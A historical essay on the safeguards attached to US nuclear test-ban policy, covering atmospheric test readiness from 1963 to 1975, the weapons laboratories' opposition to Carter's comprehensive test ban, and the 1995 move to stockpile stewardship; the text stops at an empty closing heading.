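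American agencies equipped about 120 seismic stations around the world with standard instruments, and in 1965 they completed an array of several hundred seismometers in Montana. The AEC and the Defense Atomic Support Agency also set off nuclear explosions to learn how to detect other countries' tests. One of these, in 1964, tested how shocks pass between layers of ground. Scientists who reviewed it concluded that seismic stations could monitor large Soviet explosions.

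They were less sure about small ones. A country might muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavern. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency writes that a 1964 explosion in Mississippi showed how hard this would be. But that device was packed tightly in salt, and it was useful for studying muffling mainly because it left a cavity. In 1966 scientists exploded a much smaller device in the cavity and recorded a signal about seventy times weaker than a tightly packed explosion of the same size would have produced, which showed that muffling worked, at least for small tests. This made little difference to the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests, but it mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to ban them.

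The satellites also left some doubt about tests in the atmosphere. In September 1979 one of them recorded a double flash far south of Africa, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test. In 1963 the Chiefs had worried that the Soviets might test undetected over remote parts of the southern hemisphere.

### Readiness to test in the atmosphere

Underground testing, laboratory work and intelligence would all have continued in some form without a treaty. Safeguard C (1963) was more unusual because it required the United States to keep ships, aircraft, islands and trained crews ready for tests it had just promised not to carry out.

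The AEC and the Defense Atomic Support Agency shared the work. Under a 1965 agreement, the Defense Department supplied the ships, aircraft, missiles and weather data. The AEC provided the nuclear devices and the equipment to fire them, and handled public safety away from the test sites. A joint task force would take command if testing resumed. It had 159 authorised posts in mid-1965, far more than the Army had kept at its Pacific proving ground during the moratorium.

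Their main base was Johnston Atoll, about 700 nautical miles from Honolulu, where the two agencies had committed $55 million for improvements in 1963 and 1964. The atoll had launch pads, assembly buildings and a hangar. In Hawaii, crews loaded bombers at Barbers Point and operated instrument aircraft from Hickam Air Force Base, and Sandia launched research rockets from Kauai.

Sandia's *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, an exhibit by the laboratory's historians, describes how the crews practised. The Air Force and the laboratories turned three military versions of the Boeing 707 into flying laboratories for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Every year from 1964 to 1968, the task force held a full-scale exercise in the Pacific. B-52 bombers dropped test vehicles filled with devices that imitated the radiation and magnetic effects of a nuclear explosion, and the instrument aircraft recorded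 the results. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people, 170 of them from Sandia.

Between exercises the laboratories used the aircraft for science. In 1966 Sandia's crew followed a solar eclipse off the coast of Brazil at 600 miles an hour, which extended the darkness from less than two minutes to just over three. Other flights studied the northern and southern lights. The research was useful in itself, and Sandia's historians say its interesting problems also helped keep the crews ready. There is little sign that the boredom Kennedy had feared ended the programme.

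The annual cost of the readiness programme is hard to determine. The AEC's $109.8 million also covered extra underground tests, and McNamara expected standby work to draw on about $200 million that the two agencies had already requested for testing in general. The same scientists and some of the same equipment served both purposes, so even the officials running the programme might have found it hard to separate the costs.

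The programme did reach one of its main targets. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) records that by 1965 the United States could have begun dropping test devices from aircraft, and launching some on missiles, two months after an order. That matched Gilpatric's target for weapons already in the stockpile.

### The cuts of 1969

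By 1968 the military had less need to test bombs dropped from aircraft and more need to test at high altitude. Underground tests could not show all the effects of missile-defence warheads exploding above the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse from one of the last high-altitude tests, in 1962, had affected street lights in Honolulu, more than 800 miles away, and the treaty had taken effect before scientists could study such pulses further. A new national plan therefore put more emphasis on high-altitude tests of missile-defence warheads. These tests needed rockets and new instruments, which made it harder to start testing quickly.

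In October 1969 the AEC and the Defense Department decided to spend less and accept a slower return to testing. Officials testified that the reasons were both technical and budgetary. The agencies ended the joint exercises, cut contractor support by about half and stopped keeping a stock of sampling rockets. They would develop new instruments only to the prototype stage and order the rest if a president decided to test. The Air Force took over Johnston Atoll, and crews moved the launchers from its rocket pads into storage. Offices and warehouses in Hawaii went to other agencies, including the Post Office, on condition that the test organisation could have them back. The AEC also disposed of vehicles and office furniture that it would have to replace before testing again.

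The Atomic Energy Commission expected the next version of the national plan to allow five or six months before the first tests of new designs. High-altitude tests for Spartan, a missile-defence interceptor, would take twelve to fourteen months to prepare. Both periods were about twice as long as Gilpatric's targets.

John Foster, the former Livermore director, had thought the treaty dangerous. As the Pentagon's head of research, he now helped manage its safeguards on a smaller budget, and his office had to check whether the reduced effort at Johnston Atoll still met the country's readiness goals.

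After that, nobody seems to have been eager to do the job. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, renamed the Defense Nuclear Agency, gave up the last of its bases in 1971 because the secretary of defense had decided that it should not run any. In 1973 the Air Force transferred Johnston Atoll to the agency. *Radiological Cleanup of Enewetak Atoll*, a history of work at another former test site, says that the agency did not have the resources to manage a base. The readiness programme shrank sharply in 1974. By Sandia's account it ended in 1975, as funding disappeared and it became clear that the United States would not resume atmospheric tests.

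### How the Chiefs judged the results

The Joint Chiefs reviewed the safeguards in periodic reports to the secretary of defense. Their fifteenth report, in July 1977, covered July 1975 to September 1976. The Chiefs found support for readiness adequate, but support for underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate". Censors later removed the finding on detection, but the remaining words include "however", so the finding was probably less favourable.

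The Chiefs wanted more money for the weapons laboratories. They wrote that laboratories and detection would matter even more if President Carter's negotiations led to a complete ban, and that the laboratories' work would then become critical to keeping a viable nuclear deterrent.

Readiness received a good mark even though the exercises had stopped years before, much of the equipment was in storage or gone, and by Sandia's account the programme itself had ended. The most likely explanation is that President Ford had lowered the standard from prompt readiness to a "basic capability" in January 1976, halfway through the period under review.

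The Chiefs could embarrass an administration with their reports, but they had little other leverage. They had already given their support in August 1963, and the treaty did not lapse if a later budget fell short. They could ask for more money each year, but they had to compete with everyone else's requests. The laboratories were in a better position than the readiness programme because the armed services still wanted new warheads and needed the laboratories to design them. Few people outside the readiness programme had a similar reason to defend it.

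Vague promises made this kind of slippage easier. The Congressional Research Service argues that people disagreed about whether governments had kept the safeguards partly because the safeguards did not say how to measure progress. Readiness was an exception. Gilpatric had set targets in months, so anyone who knew them could see that the government had fallen behind by 1970. There was no comparable number for judging whether testing was still vigorous or a laboratory still modern.

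### Money or need?

According to the Congressional Research Service, Ford made the change because underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, resuming atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular, and staying ready to resume them quickly was expensive. Sandia's historians list the change among the causes of the programme's end in 1975, but Ford made it in January 1976, so it looks more like official recognition that the programme had already ended. Ford also dropped the original wording about the Soviet Union abandoning the treaty.

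By 1976 there was a good case that the United States no longer needed the programme. The Soviet Union had not returned to atmospheric testing in the thirteen years since the treaty. A 1972 agreement had limited both sides' missile defences, which removed much of the reason for high-altitude tests. The armed services were not about to use the programme when Ford gave it up.

The case was weaker in 1969, when officials made the most important cuts. Their plans still called for high-altitude tests of missile-defence warheads, and they gave those tests more emphasis even as they accepted a wait of a year or more. They knowingly reduced readiness while they still had a use for it, partly to save money, and most of the need disappeared only afterwards. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty in 1970, the United States would have been slower to respond than Kennedy's officials had promised the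 Senate.

The promise formally remained in place for another two decades. In 1984 the Energy and Defense Departments agreed to keep Johnston Atoll available and to run other experiments there so that its facilities would stay usable. In September 1990 the Senate approved the 1974 threshold treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions by 98 votes to 0. It included a new version of the safeguards in its resolution, whereas the earlier version had been only in a letter from the president.

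The new wording required less. Underground testing now had to be "effective and continuing", whereas the Chiefs had demanded that it be comprehensive and aggressive. The readiness safeguard kept Ford's weaker wording, and the detection safeguard became two, one for monitoring explosions and one for intelligence. The Senate also said the safeguards should be consistent with "national interests and resources", so a future government could cite a tight budget to justify doing less.

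Two years later Congress overrode the first of these promises. With the Cold War over, it imposed a nine-month halt to all nuclear tests, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law in October 1992. The United States had carried out its last test that September. In 1993 Congress barred any further spending on readiness for atmospheric tests, and the negotiators who settled the bill's final text said the country no longer needed this readiness. The same section of the law, *50 USC 2531*, set aside $211.3 million for one year to maintain the Nevada test site and keep the ability to resume underground testing there, which had still been permitted in 1963.

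## The laboratories' opposition to Carter's comprehensive test ban, 1977 to 1980

Fifteen years before Congress halted American nuclear testing, President Jimmy Carter tried to end it by treaty. He wanted to ban underground tests as well as the kinds already outlawed. Safeguard A (1963) had guaranteed the weapons laboratories continued underground testing, their most important work. Carter could not repeat that guarantee, so his officials had to find something else to offer the laboratories.

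### What Carter proposed

As a candidate in May 1976, Carter called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop all nuclear explosions for five years. In office he wanted a permanent ban instead, according to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a Columbia University thesis that draws on declassified papers. He hoped a ban would slow the superpowers' arms race and discourage other countries from building bombs. Five days after his inauguration he ordered a review of how to end all testing.

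Formal talks with the Soviet Union and Britain began in October 1977. The main obstacle at first was the Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, a counterpart to Livermore's Plowshare. American officials feared that the Soviets would pass off weapons tests as engineering. The Soviet delegation revised its position that November, and the later draft suspended peaceful explosions for the life of the treaty. Leonard cites an estimate that the negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of the text by the end of the year, but the National Academies note that people disagreed about how close the two sides were.

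### Could warheads last without tests?

Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, opposed the ban. Their main argument was that a warhead's materials age, so without occasional nuclear tests no one could stay confident in the stockpile's reliability indefinitely.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed this with the directors and reported their views to the secretary of defense on 30 May 1978. The directors said the most modern American warheads could not be maintained without nuclear tests. They also estimated the smallest test yield that would be enough, but censors later removed the figure. At a White House meeting on 2 May, the Chiefs and the Energy Department, which now ran the laboratories, had said three to five kilotons would be enough. The Chiefs found the directors persuasive. They added that Soviet warheads might suffer less under a ban,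 because Soviet missiles could carry heavier warheads with cruder, more forgiving designs.

That August three physicists wrote to Carter to disagree. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos until 1970, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division for more than twenty years, and Richard Garwin had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. They said the laboratories had kept the stockpile reliable almost entirely without nuclear tests, by taking sample weapons apart, inspecting them and testing the non-nuclear components. The laboratories had very rarely exploded a stockpiled weapon just to check that it worked. When parts deteriorated, factories could make new ones to the original specifications. The FAS had argued in June that the country had never done much reliability testing and did not need much.

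The government's own review, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* from early 1977, supports them on the history. Officials from several agencies agreed that reliability tests had not generally been necessary, but they gave a different reason. The United States had replaced its weapons fairly quickly, so few had been around long enough to raise the question. Under a long ban, the same warheads would have to last for decades, and nobody had experience of that.

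The directors' side also had evidence of problems. The Chiefs wrote that serious faults had appeared in the stockpile within periods as short as five years, and that some could disable every warhead of a type. Censors removed most of the detail, so outsiders cannot judge much of this evidence. The untested weapons that performed worse than expected after the earlier moratorium are evidence against fielding new designs without tests, but they do not show that a tested design will fail if it is left unchanged. Bradbury and his colleagues wanted only to keep tested designs unchanged.

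The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. In April 1978 the Chiefs listed five minimum reasons for testing. One was to find and fix faults in existing weapons. The others were to replace weapons at the end of their lives, fit existing warheads to new missiles and aircraft, add safety and security features, and make sure weapons could survive nearby nuclear explosions. Their example of replacement was the W82, a new artillery shell that was to succeed the W48. Under a ban, a country could keep its W48s working and still be unable to introduce the W82. So the physicists could be right that the existing stockpile would last, while the Chiefs were right that a ban would block much of what they wanted to do.

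The 1977 working group agreed that any loss of reliability would be slight for up to about five years but might become significant after ten or twenty. Many weapon designers expected confidence in the stockpile to be almost gone after twenty years. Others thought this overstated, partly because the United States had never made a serious effort to prepare designs, factories and procedures for a world without tests. It did not make that effort until the 1990s. In December 1977 the Chiefs had objected to a Pentagon draft that seemed to rely on future technology to solve the reliability problem, because they did not want the deterrent to depend on speculation.

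### From a permanent ban to three years

By April 1978 Carter was already talking about a treaty that would expire. The British prime minister, James Callaghan, told him by telephone that experts in both countries now wanted a few explosions during the treaty to check existing weapons. According to the paraphrase in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter replied that some tests might be needed after the treaty expired, but that allowing them earlier "would short-circuit the basic thrust of the treaty". Callaghan agreed, and said nobody would believe the two governments were serious about a ban that included explosions.

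On 2 May, Carter's senior advisers discussed a British proposal for a ban with a fixed term, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting. Harold Brown, the former Livermore director who was now secretary of defense, wanted the government to announce that it planned to resume testing when the ban expired, rather than just keep the option. He argued that this would make it easier to keep laboratory staff and win over Congress, and that anyone who wanted to extend the ban would then have to make the case for it. The State Department and the arms control agency worried that other countries would see little point in joining a ban that the United States had already promised to end.

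The Energy Department preferred three years but said it could "live with" five if the government planned to test again. Everyone at the meeting except the Chiefs could support some form of fixed-term treaty. General David Jones, speaking for the Chiefs, cited the laboratory directors' opinion as one reason for opposing a ban, but acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on a treaty with no end date. The committee agreed to ask the directors about a shorter one.

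On 20 May Carter settled on a five-year treaty. He would tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing afterwards, only to check safety and reliability, unless such tests proved unnecessary. The Chiefs complained that this wording might stop the United States from developing new weapons even after the treaty expired.

Carter also ruled out tests in the kiloton range while the treaty was in force, which left only very small experiments. On 12 June his advisers considered yields from a few pounds of explosive up to a few hundred tons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, said that without kiloton tests the laboratories' ability to keep their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. Within weeks Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had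 drafted instructions for a three-year treaty that allowed experiments with yields below 100 pounds, and Carter wrote "ok" on the draft (*Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*).

Agnew and Batzel also argued against the ban to Carter in person that summer. In an interview in the early 1980s, Agnew said he had no doubt that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

He was probably claiming too much. Carter had been thinking about an expiry date since at least April, when he told Callaghan that nobody had yet brought him the question of testing during the treaty. Carter never gave the laboratories the kiloton tests they wanted, and he did not give up on the treaty. At the signing of the second strategic arms treaty (SALT II) in June 1979, he handed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a note saying that they must conclude a test ban "with or without Britain", according to a footnote to another State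 Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

Others had reasons to want a short treaty too. The British had proposed a fixed term. The Soviets worried that China and France would keep testing, and the 1977 working group had doubted that Moscow would accept a permanent ban without regular reviews. A three-year term also let the Soviets put off a final decision on peaceful explosions. The directors may have influenced Carter more through the Chiefs, who could hardly have made the case about reliability without them, and through Schlesinger, who pressed for three years.

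### What the laboratories were offered

Carter's 1977 working group suggested a safeguards package modelled on the one from 1963, without the underground tests. The government would try to keep up weapons research, production and simulation, stay ready to test again, and work hard on detecting Soviet cheating. In May 1978 the president's advisers agreed that any fixed-term treaty should come with a strong safeguards programme, and the three-year instructions called for a detailed plan by 31 July. The State Department's historians did not find a copy of the plan. None of the surviving summaries of these discussions mentions a budget for the laboratories, so it is hard to say how generous the offer would have been.

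According to the Chiefs, the laboratory directors thought it unlikely that enough skilled scientists and engineers would stay through a five-year halt, "even under the incentives of a strong safeguards program". Kennedy had raised much the same worry in 1962. Most of the test staff had stayed through the earlier moratorium, but a five-year ban would have lasted considerably longer.

A shorter treaty made the laboratories less hostile, though not supportive. In July 1978 Schlesinger forwarded the directors' comments on the three-year proposal (*Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant*). He said three years was clearly better than five, because designers would lose their skills later, but it would still be hard to motivate good people to stay. They would need "tangible assurances" that the country meant to resume testing, and enough resources to restart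 a worthwhile programme. The Chiefs had still considered the risks serious in June, but said a safeguards programme that guaranteed new tests when the treaty ended could partly offset them.

By then the argument about reliability had become much weaker. Schlesinger expected three years without tests to do limited harm. His remaining technical worry was the boosted primary, the first stage of a warhead, in which a small amount of fusion fuel strengthens the fission explosion that sets off the rest. He thought a fault was unlikely to appear in an important weapon during the ban. Since some risk remained, he wanted the administration to explain what the country would get in return. The Chiefs had asked for something similar in 1963.

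All the agencies at the May meeting agreed that experiments with yields of even a few pounds or tons would help to keep the laboratories going and to solve some stockpile problems. The Chiefs wanted much more, and by 1979 they were asking for the treaty to state openly any permission to experiment, with no limits on the type, place or purpose of an experiment. But the negotiators in Geneva never settled how the treaty would treat small experiments.

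Permission for tests of three to five kilotons probably had the best chance of winning the laboratories over, since their own department had said that tests of this size would solve the reliability problem. But Carter and Callaghan thought that explosions during the treaty would defeat its purpose, and the working group had warned in 1977 that a treaty allowing larger tests should be called a threshold ban. The other promising offer was a short halt with testing guaranteed at the end. Both offers would have let the laboratories test, either during the ban or soon after it. Money and new equipment might have helped to keep staff, but there is little sign that either director would have given up testing in return.

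Moving towards the laboratories' position also made the treaty less useful. A three-year ban was likely to do less to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Chiefs made this point in September 1978, when they questioned what a ban of three to five years with an announced option to resume testing could achieve, though in June they had preferred three years to five. The shorter term also gave Washington a reason to ask for fewer seismic stations in the Soviet Union, ten simple ones instead of fifteen, and Schlesinger warned that this would make cheating harder to detect.

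### Why there was no treaty

The dispute over verification was real, and better treatment of the laboratories would not have ended it. The Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviets could carry out small tests without being caught, which would keep Soviet designers in practice while American designers lost their skills. In July 1978 the Chiefs' staff described the proposed treaty as a threshold ban for the Soviet Union and a complete ban for the United States. Carter's officials thought the risk was tolerable, partly because the Soviets could never be sure what American instruments would detect.

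The negotiators made progress on monitoring. They agreed that a country could ask to inspect a suspicious event, and that the other side would either allow the inspection or explain its refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted ten unmanned seismic stations on its territory. The Soviets then demanded ten in Britain too, and the British refused because their country was much smaller. Both sides regarded the issue as a matter of principle and would not give way.

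SALT II was probably the more important cause of delay. Carter wanted the Senate to approve it first, and he needed senior military officers to support it. He could have lost both treaties by pursuing a test ban that those officers disliked. Leonard accepts the historian Olav Njølstad's argument that Carter decided in the summer of 1978 to hold back the test ban until after the SALT II vote. Leonard himself concludes that opposition inside the government led Carter to keep changing his terms, which prevented a treaty in 1978.

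The two explanations overlap, because the Chiefs' opposition to a test ban mattered more while Carter needed their support for SALT II. If the laboratories had been content, the Chiefs would have lost one of their best arguments, and Carter might have been willing to move faster. But the Chiefs would still have had doubts about verification and wanted tests for new weapons.

Carter's own actions did not always help the test ban. Leonard found that in January 1979 Carter secretly offered China technology for its underground nuclear tests, without first telling the State Department, while his diplomats were still trying to persuade the Soviet Union and India to stop testing.

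The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate soon stopped considering SALT II. The National Academies judge that the prospects for a test ban then disappeared, but they would have expected the laboratories and many retired officers to fight a ban even if SALT II had been approved. It is hard to see how any bargain with Los Alamos and Livermore could have saved the treaty by then. The delegations kept meeting for most of 1980 and went home after Ronald Reagan was elected president in November. His administration decided that a complete ban would not be in the country's interest for the time being and did not resume the talks.

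## Stockpile stewardship and the 1995 decision for a complete test ban

The next attempt at a complete ban grew out of a halt that the laboratories had not agreed to. In October 1992, Congress stopped nuclear testing for nine months. After that, the Energy Department could hold a few more tests, but only until the end of September 1996. Laboratory officials put the number of tests allowed at 15. Mosher (1997), in *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gives 18.

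Those last tests were a form of compensation. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, explained in a 1997 letter to Senator Jon Kyl that he had wanted them because they would help his laboratory prepare for a ban. The letter appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). President Bush told Congress in January 1993 that so few tests would not teach scientists how to do without testing. Bill Clinton took office that month and allowed none of them.

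In July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium and said he would seek a complete ban. In Senate testimony, Victor Reis, who then ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes, dated the start of stockpile stewardship to that announcement (Reis 1997). In November 1993, Congress used the annual defence act to order a stewardship programme to preserve the country's core skills in nuclear weapons, including design.

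The laboratories had therefore lost nuclear testing before they had a substitute they trusted. Hecker told Kyl that by August 1995 budgets had been falling steeply for six years, some of his best people had left or were about to leave, and nobody had firm plans for making new plutonium parts.

### The dispute over very small tests

In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, agreed to finish negotiating a complete test ban by the end of 1996. American officials still had not decided whether the ban should cover very small explosions. That spring the laboratory directors met Energy Department and military leaders at the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, and discussed what scientists could learn at different yields. The table summarizes Hecker's and other experts' accounts.

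| Yield | What a test could show |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds of explosive (hydronuclear) | Whether an accident could set off any nuclear yield |
| 100 tons | Part of the fission process, before boosting starts |
| 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn |
| 1 kiloton | Most of what Los Alamos wanted to know about existing warheads |
| 10 kilotons | Whether most warhead designs work |
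| More than 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a very serious fault has worked |

In *Siegfried Hecker's Interview (Part 3)*, Hecker recalled that most people at the meeting favoured a limit of a few hundred tons, but that the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, did not. Los Alamos wanted to be able to do more hydronuclear experiments, the smallest tests, because it had learned important safety lessons from those it did during the earlier moratorium. Livermore thought these experiments were less important.

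JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on defence, studied the same question. Fourteen people wrote the study, including Richard Garwin, who had disputed the laboratories' case for testing in 1978, and Freeman Dyson, who had testified for the 1963 treaty. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reported on 3 August that the United States could have high confidence in its existing warheads. The group based this finding on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous twenty years.

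They found little use for hydronuclear tests. Keeping the yield that low requires altering a warhead's first stage so drastically that the test reveals little about how the real one would perform. Such a test could confirm that a warhead was safe in an accident, but they saw no need for more confirmation. They thought tests of up to 100 tons would be a partial and possibly misleading guide to performance.

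Tests of 500 tons were more useful. If the boost gas began to burn, scientists could estimate with some confidence how an identical warhead would perform at full strength. But factories would have to rebuild warheads years later, perhaps with different materials, and scientists would have to test a rebuilt warhead to learn whether it worked. A few years of small tests would improve the theory of boosting but could not show whether a warhead rebuilt in 2010 would work. The tests would have to continue indefinitely, which Drell and colleagues said would turn a complete ban into a threshold ban. The 15 tests that Congress had allowed would have had much the same limitation.

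The study recommended steady funding for stewardship, whether or not the treaty allowed small tests, because warheads would still need upkeep. It also recommended increasing warheads' performance margins, for instance by replacing the boost gas more often. If a very serious fault appeared, the United States might have to leave the treaty and carry out a test of more than 10 kilotons.

Not everyone in the military was persuaded. An Air Force officer who had worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon argued in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* that the treaty should allow such experiments (Florick, 1996). Florick pointed out that most American warheads had a design life of 20 years, and that their average age, then 13, would reach 20 in 2004 if no new weapons were built.

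### Winning over the Joint Chiefs and the directors

General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to advise Clinton on the ban. In the summer of 1995 he asked the three laboratory directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not honestly say yes, but also could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. Hecker believed that Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had said it was necessary.

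They then discussed what it would take to do without tests. Hecker worried that a future director might find it very hard to tell the White House that he had lost confidence in a weapon. As Hecker remembered it, Shalikashvili suggested asking the directors every year whether they still had confidence in the weapons. Before then, a director had certified a weapon only once, when it entered the stockpile.

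In early August, Reis and Charles Curtis, the Energy Department's acting deputy secretary, telephoned Hecker to say that Clinton had chosen a zero-yield test ban. Curtis asked Hecker to endorse a sentence in which Clinton would say the directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent. The following week, Hecker said he had agreed on the condition that the safeguards worked out during the deliberations were part of the strategy. He also told the two officials not to present him as a supporter of the treaty. "I accept it, but I do not promote it," he said in the later interview.

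In his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* of 11 August, Clinton (1995) announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, and hoped this would lead the negotiating countries to an early agreement. He cited the directors' assurance, but acknowledged that stewardship might fail and that existing instruments would not reliably detect very small tests.

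"Zero" was a political term, since even plutonium sitting on a shelf gives off a little nuclear energy as some of its atoms split on their own. In practice, the Americans took the ban to cover any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which ruled out hydronuclear experiments but left subcritical ones legal. They also considered laser fusion legal, although a successful fusion experiment releases a small burst of nuclear energy.

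### How stewardship replaces a test

Mosher compared the laboratories' task to maintaining a fleet of cars for decades without starting an engine, while guaranteeing that nearly all of them would run. The 1978 argument over reliability had shown that scientists seldom used tests to judge old warheads, but they had never had to keep warheads for so long.

The work starts with technicians taking apart sample warheads to look for corrosion and decay. They can test batteries, detonators and electronics fully in a laboratory. Tritium, the radioactive gas used in boosting, decays at about 5.5 per cent a year, so they replace it regularly. The explosive that surrounds the plutonium is harder to judge, because decades of gentle heat from the plutonium can change it. The plutonium is the least familiar material, since nobody made it in quantity before the 1940s.

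Scientists check whether the explosive still squeezes the core evenly by building a mock primary, the warhead's first stage, with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They set off the explosive and X-ray the metal as it collapses. Los Alamos was building a machine that would take these X-rays from two directions.

A substitute metal may not behave exactly like plutonium, so the laboratories also run subcritical experiments on real plutonium underground at the Nevada test site.

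Neither experiment reaches the temperatures at which fusion happens. To reach them, Livermore planned the National Ignition Facility, where 192 laser beams would deliver 500 trillion watts to a tiny target for about three billionths of a second. The goal, which Livermore did not reach until 2022, was ignition, the point at which the fuel starts to burn by fusion.

No single experiment covers a whole explosion, so scientists use computer models to combine the results of different experiments. They check a model by testing whether it reproduces the results of old nuclear tests, including the failures. A new warhead is symmetrical enough to model in two dimensions, but old parts decay unevenly, so modeling them takes three. The planners wanted computing power to grow 100,000-fold.

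Finally, the people responsible must sign a yearly assessment of the weapons. Each laboratory reviews the other's work, and the directors write to the secretaries of energy and defence about each weapon their laboratories designed. The head of Strategic Command sends a separate judgement, based partly on advice from a panel of former weapon designers and officers. The yearly assessment continues, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor.

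### How scientists would judge an ageing defect

At the centre of a warhead's first stage, the primary, is a hollow plutonium shell called the pit, which can change with age. As the plutonium atoms decay, they produce helium, which can collect in tiny bubbles, and uranium atoms, which recoil and knock neighbouring atoms out of place. A damaged shell might collapse differently and mix too much with the boost gas. The primary could then be too weak to set off the second stage, and a weapon meant to yield several hundred kilotons might yield less than one kiloton.

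Scientists would first measure the damage and use subcritical experiments to compare old plutonium with new. They would put the results into a model that already reproduced past tests, and work out the lowest yield they could expect from the aged primary. The important quantity is the performance margin:

margin = lowest expected yield of the primary − lowest yield that will set off the second stage

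The real numbers are secret, but invented ones can illustrate the judgement. Suppose the second stage needs 5 kilotons from the primary, and a new primary would give at least 8, a margin of 3. If ageing lowers that minimum yield to 7, the margin is still 2, and the laboratory might just keep monitoring the warhead. If ageing lowers it to 4, the warhead may fail. The laboratory could then try fresher boost gas or a new pit, and the other design laboratory would check the repair. If nothing restored confidence in the warhead, the director would have to report that in the yearly letter.

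Both design laboratories soon had to assess warhead changes or problems without nuclear tests. Livermore was strengthening the structure of its W87 missile warhead to keep it in service longer. Its director, Bruce Tarter, wrote to Kyl that in earlier years he would have ordered a nuclear test of the change, but that he now expected to certify it from old test results, non-nuclear experiments and computer models. Hecker reported several problems since 1992 that Los Alamos would once have settled with a test in the kiloton range.

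### The six safeguards

The White House attached six safeguards to the announcement and republished them in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997), which made them conditions for entering the treaty. Four are much the same as those on the 1963 list.

| 1963 | 1995 |
|---|---|
| A: vigorous underground testing | A: stockpile stewardship, with a broad range of continuing experiments |
| B: modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | B: the same promise in similar words |
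| C: readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere | C: a "basic capability" to resume any test that the treaty bans |
| D: better detection and better knowledge of foreign nuclear work | D: research to improve monitoring; E: intelligence on nuclear weapons worldwide |
| No equivalent | F: readiness to leave the treaty if a vital warhead can no longer be certified |

Safeguard A of 1963 had let the laboratories continue their main work, nuclear testing, underground. The 1995 version replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, so laboratory budgets mattered much more than they had in 1963. If Congress stopped funding stewardship, the laboratories would have no substitute for testing.

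In 1963 the Chiefs had wanted to be able to leave that year's treaty quickly if the Soviets cheated. Safeguard F (1995) dealt mainly with faults in America's own warheads. If the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a vital weapon, the president "would be prepared", after consulting Congress, to withdraw from the test ban and test.

Safeguard F reassured the directors, but people disagreed about whether any president would use it. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer at Livermore, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he dreaded a public debate about withdrawal while the world knew that an important American weapon might not work. Hecker himself thought F would be extremely difficult to use, and said he had understood that the ban meant the end of testing.

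Resuming tests would also be slow. In 1997 Tarter estimated that the Nevada site needed two to three years to prepare a test, and Exchange Monitor has more recently given the same range. A Pentagon advisory committee had concluded, as Kennedy had said in 1962, that good people would not stay long if their only job was to be ready to test. The subcritical experiments partly solved this by giving the Nevada crews real work. Even so, Hecker wrote, only a few people still knew how to contain a nuclear explosion underground.

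### What the laboratories were promised

In his announcement, Clinton said that stewardship would need support from both parties "over the next decade and beyond", and promised to seek it from Congress. The Energy Department planned to spend at least $4 billion a year, about half on research and half on maintaining and rebuilding warheads. Mosher estimated the total at $61 billion from 1997 to 2010. Adjusted for inflation, the yearly average was only slightly below what the country spent on similar work during the Cold War, when the laboratories were still designing and testing new weapons.

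The estimate soon rose to $4.5 billion a year for ten years, according to a statement by Senator Harry Reid of Nevada printed in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998). This was $500 million a year more than the administration had just requested. Reid accepted the officials' explanation that they were still learning what the programme required, and thought they probably had much more to learn.

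In September 1995, after a review of the federal laboratories, Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories. The Energy Department argued that it needed two independent design laboratories because, without tests, each had to check the other's judgement. A panel the department had commissioned that year thought reviewers could check a laboratory's judgement adequately without a second laboratory.

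The largest new facility was the National Ignition Facility. *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, 1995) put the cost of building and running it at about $4.5 billion. Tarter expected about 85 per cent of the facility's experiments to concern weapon physics. The department also planned faster computers, better X-ray machines and Atlas, a $43 million machine at Los Alamos that would use pulses of electricity to study materials. The department had not yet approved Jupiter, a $240 million machine for simulating the X-rays from a nuclear explosion.

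### Were the new facilities a payment?

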